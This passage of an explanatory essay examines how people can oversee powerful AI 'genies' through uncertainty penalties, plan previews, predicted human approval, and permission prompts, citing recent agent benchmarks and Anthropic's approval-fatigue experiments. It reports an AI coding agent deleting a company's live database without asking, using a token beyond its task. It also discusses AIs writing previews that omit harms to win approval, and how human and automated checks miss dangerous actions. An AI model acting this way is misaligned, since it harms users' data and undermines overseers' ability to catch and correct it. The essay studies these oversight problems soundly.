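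Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's errors are larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward model's score for each answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, choosing answers by the reward model's score alone gave at most 79.3 per cent accuracy, which fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a benchmark outside mathematics, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7 per cent using the reward model alone and 22.1 per cent when the reward model was ignored and the most familiar answer chosen.

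The reward model had not learned this caution on its own, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view. But it was also a weak judge, and Christiano's argument assumes a good one.

As with the burritos, the result depended on how familiarity was measured. When Yu and colleagues used the features of a random network, accuracy at 512 candidates was 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for the reward model's features with the same penalty strength. A more accurate predictor also did slightly worse, because it had become good at reproducing strange answers too. If that holds more widely, a cleverer genie might find fewer things unfamiliar. Some of the gain may be superficial. In one case the penalty moved a wordy wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, probably because the answer ignored the required format. Choosing among 512 answers from a small language model is also a much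 weaker search than the one described in Arbital's warnings.

The penalty stands in for a measure of uncertainty, which ordinary reward models lack. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a single score carries no principled measure of it. They propose that the model give a probability distribution over the reward r, and rank answers by −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where E is the average over that distribution and a smaller β means more pessimism. An answer with an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 averages 5, but with β at 1 it rates only about 0.7, below an answer certain to score 1. The formula can protect someone from a poisoned burrito only if the distribution gives some weight to the possibility of poison.

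### When the order needs something new

Caution of this kind reduces performance, though not always by much. Christiano wrote on Arbital that it leaves an AI at a "significant disadvantage" against one without it, and Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for staying so close to familiar answers that it blocked better ones. But Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, penalised designs in regions where their model's predictions were unreliable. This produced fewer pathological designs on one dataset, and in a separate antibody task they still found variants that bound more strongly to their target.

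Those antibodies were improvements on known ones, but a genie ordered to cure a cancer that nobody has cured has no successful plan to imitate. It can combine familiar steps, which may not be enough, or it can propose unfamiliar steps and flag them. If it does the latter, the operator may have to judge a plan made up mostly of flagged steps.

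## Would checking the plan before acting catch a harmful reading?

An operator who has to judge unfamiliar steps needs to see them before the genie takes them. Bostrom suggested a preview for this purpose. *Superintelligence 15* describes it as the genie saying what it will do before doing it. After receiving an order, the genie works out a plan and reports the steps, the results it expects, and any points where it is unsure what the operator would want. The operator can ask questions, and the genie acts only if the operator approves the plan.

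A genie told to fill a cauldron might report that it plans to burst the water main above the workshop. The operator would say no, and the task would be delayed by a minute. Checking the plan first is attractive because people usually find it much easier to recognise a bad plan than to rule out every bad plan in advance. The user of the Outcome Pump never thought to forbid an explosion, but would have rejected a plan that involved one.

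Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* adds that once the AI has found a good plan, the user must be able to confirm, through further questions, that it is acceptable. *User querying* lists the ways this can fail: the AI may not raise something bad, the user may not see that it is bad, or the AI may drift towards bad plans that the user will mistake for good ones.

### What the genie leaves out

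Katja Grace doubts, in her notes on Bostrom's chapter, that a preview would help much against a subtle mistake about values. The future that follows from a plan is far too large to fit in a human brain or a short conversation, so the genie has to summarise it. A genie that understands its operator fairly well will already have avoided the blatant faults. The operator will notice a subtler one only if the genie points it out, which it will do only if it suspects that the operator might object. A preview is therefore useful when the genie knows that a feature might matter but not whether the operator would hate it. If the genie is wrong about its operator's values and doesn't know how, it will leave out the detail that matters.

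The genie could partly address this by reporting whatever would surprise the operator, such as the infertility caused by the cancer drug. But every plan has countless unforeseen consequences, nearly all trivial, and picking out the important ones takes some idea of what people care about. The operator can also ask questions, but only about dangers that come to mind. Grace's argument is probably weakest for small orders, since a plan to make one burrito is far easier to summarise than a plan to reorganise a country's farms.

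### Plans chosen to win approval

An AI's design could also make its previews misleading, even if nobody intended that. Yudkowsky writes in *User manipulation* that an AI whose goals involve its users has, by default, a reason to influence them. This applies even to an AI that follows instructions, because it will predict more success if the instructions are easy. Arbital's *User maximization* gives the general rule that a designer who tells an AI to maximise something that includes the user's response has told it to optimise the user.

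Suppose the genie ranks its options by the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and the cauldron gets filled only if the operator approves. A report that omits the flooded workshop then ranks above one that mentions it. The designer could keep approval out of the ranking, so that the genie chooses a plan on other grounds before showing it to the operator. But the genie still has to write the report, and Arbital lists as an open problem how an AI can explain things to people without searching for whatever explanation gets the best reaction.

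Refusals can make a harmful plan more likely to get through if the genie treats each refusal as a request for another version. Suppose the operator catches 90 per cent of harmful plans, and the genie answers every refusal with a different harmful plan. If the checks are independent, the chance that a harmful plan has got through by the seventh attempt is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. An operator who refuses a dangerous plan should find out why the genie proposed it before looking at the next.

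### How reliable does the genie have to be?

If a genie reads each order safely 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will produce about ten harmful readings over 1,000 orders. At 99.999999 per cent, it would average one harmful reading in every 100,000 batches of 1,000 orders. If the operator catches 90 per cent of the ten, one still gets through. That may be acceptable if the result is a spoilt burrito, but not if it kills everyone.

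Improving the genie may not help if the operator relaxes. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* illustrates this with a robotic car. If the car decides correctly 99 per cent of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. At 99.99 per cent, the driver has to step in only one day in 100, so attention and driving skills fade, and after a couple of months the car crashes. The same thing can happen with a genie, as these invented catch rates illustrate.

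| Genie's reliability | Harmful readings in 1,000 orders | Share the operator catches | Harmful readings carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 99.8% | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 99.999999% | 0.00001 | 0% | 0.00001 |

The genie in the middle row makes a fifth as many mistakes as the one above it and does more harm.

The calculation also assumes that the operator catches this genie's mistakes as reliably as mistakes in general. If the operator can't recognise five of the ten harmful readings and catches 90 per cent of the rest, an average of 5.5 get through instead of one. In the worst case, the 90 per cent figure came from practice plans in which nine out of ten faults were obvious, and the operator caught all of those and none of the others. A genie with a decent model of people would never propose the obvious ones, so all ten of its harmful readings would be subtle and the operator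 would miss them all.

More checks don't necessarily catch a harmful reading. Ten independent checks, each with an even chance of catching a fault, would all miss it about once in 1,000 times, but ten checks by people with the same blind spot could miss it every time.

### Could the genie predict the operator's answer?

Checking also takes people's time. Grace points out that a daily conversation with an AI would take little time, but an AI that had to wait for someone to understand every decision about its internal resources would be very slow and might lose out to AIs with less oversight. Paul Christiano made a similar complaint in his exchange with Yudkowsky under Arbital's entry on genies, and argued that a genie could do without most of the checking.

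Christiano starts with a genie that behaves safely when it consults people and converts it into what he calls a pseudo-genie. When the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that prediction. His weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. His strong claim adds that, if the person behaves sensibly, only a prediction that seems "obviously and badly wrong" could cause such a failure.

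Christiano expected that even a weak model of people would be enough to avoid the fatal errors, and thought most other mispredictions would do limited damage. He set aside the problem that the AI might believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to take the person's place, and base its predictions on that belief.

Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weak claim, but attached conditions. People must not answer differently because the AI only simulated the previous 99 questions instead of asking them. What the AI shows them must not change either, especially in ways that give it new opportunities to optimise its operator. The claim also has to leave aside any wrong done to detailed models of people. Most seriously, he expected most genies worth building to be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments.

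Yudkowsky argued against the strong claim by imagining ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. The person finds this absurd, though it was a reasonable guess from the data. Yudkowsky considered such cases the reason to keep people involved. A pseudo-genie that consults someone once in 100 times has a 1 per cent chance of asking about the tenth barrel. Asking only when it is unsure wouldn't help, because after nine red barrels it has little reason to be unsure.

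He also worried that small errors could add up. Suppose a person would say something important in one round out of 100. An AI that always predicts the most likely reply will be right in the other 99 rounds but will never predict the important remark. Sampling replies according to their probability would fix this simple case, but not one where the AI has the probability wrong.

By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the logic than about how the AIs would perform. Yudkowsky mostly agreed that a genie that works well with people involved could work with very little involvement, provided that "good enough" predictions meant accurate ones. But he expected less accuracy than Christiano did from the AIs people ought to build. He also suspected that Christiano was less worried about minor faults, and compared the problem to a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature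 can destroy. Christiano attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research. Neither had a test of how well an AI predicts the rare answers that matter, which is hard to judge from its average accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Do current agents ask before they act?

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026 when an AI coding agent deleted it without asking. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but the volume held the live data and the recent backups. The agent used an access token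 from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it should have asked first. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot, and reports that the data was eventually recoverable. If the agent's account is right, a preview of the expected results would have been wrong, because the agent expected to lose only test data. A preview of the steps would probably have caught the problem, since it would have shown a deletion nobody had asked for.

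In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents act on vague orders of this kind. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, published in July, has 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each family has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify its target, and how far a mistake could spread. Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of agent software and model, with confirmation switched off.

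In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the combination, it changed the wrong thing or went further than it should have. Those figures don't estimate everyday error, because only one wording in 16 fully specified both the action and the target. The effect of vagueness is more informative. Among runs with an action, 67.9 per cent were safe and successful when the prompt named the exact target, compared with 8.6 per cent when it described the target most vaguely.

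The agents asked a clarifying question in between 1.7 per cent of runs (DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode) and 44.5 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code). The software affected this rate too. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs inside Codex but only 10.5 per cent inside OpenCode. Higher stakes had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They went ahead in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0 per cent when it could spread through a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, whereas danger alone doesn't point to a missing fact.

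Newer models don't seem to have closed this gap. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports 20,160 runs of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent software packages. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. In those six versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the packages and 26.6 per cent in the fourth.

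When the order left out the constraints, agents finished the task in 77.5 per cent of runs, about as often as with complete instructions, but respected the missing constraints in only 4.7 per cent. This matters for a genie because its operator leaves most rules unmentioned.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of every run containing a question with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. With the goal missing, this raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. With the constraints missing, it raised compliance only from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent, because the agents had rarely asked. An agent can tell when it doesn't know what to produce, but it may see no reason to ask about a prohibition it has never heard of. If Grace's argument is right, much the same would be true of a genie's preview.

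### Do people read what they approve?

A question or a preview helps only if the operator thinks before answering. Claude Code's standard settings used to require approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

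The 93 per cent is the share of requests that users approved, and it doesn't show how often they were wrong. They would have made no mistakes if 93 of every 100 requests were safe and they refused the other seven, but approving 93 per cent at random would give the same figure. To find the error rate, someone has to know which requests were dangerous and count how many of those the users approved.

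Anthropic later did this in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated checker. Even so, the decline is consistent with approval fatigue. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, between eight and nine of the ten harmful readings in the earlier calculation would get through.

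The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People blocked six of the 116 it missed, about 5 per cent, compared with nearly 15 per cent of those it caught. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The excess is small, but it suggests that a second check is less valuable than it looks. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the checker missed 17 per cent. In those cases it usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission, so it faced the same problem as the genie in working out how far an order extends.

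People may be better at checking whole plans than single commands. By August, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejecting 39 per cent of the plans it presented. This is encouraging evidence for showing users a plan first, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful plans they accept.

Whether a check works also depends on what the operator is shown. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information (some reports involved both). The prompts showed a command but not its effects, and a harmless-looking command can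 run a script that does almost anything.

Their remedy is to let the agent work on a provisional version of the files, then show the user the changes before making them permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect the changes noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them. This avoids relying on the agent's forecast, which is apparently where the PocketOS agent went wrong. The method works because files are easy to copy and restore. Restoring files can't undo the leak of a password, so the system asks before an agent reads sensitive files. A genie treating a patient couldn't try the treatment on a copy first, so its operator would have to decide from a prediction.
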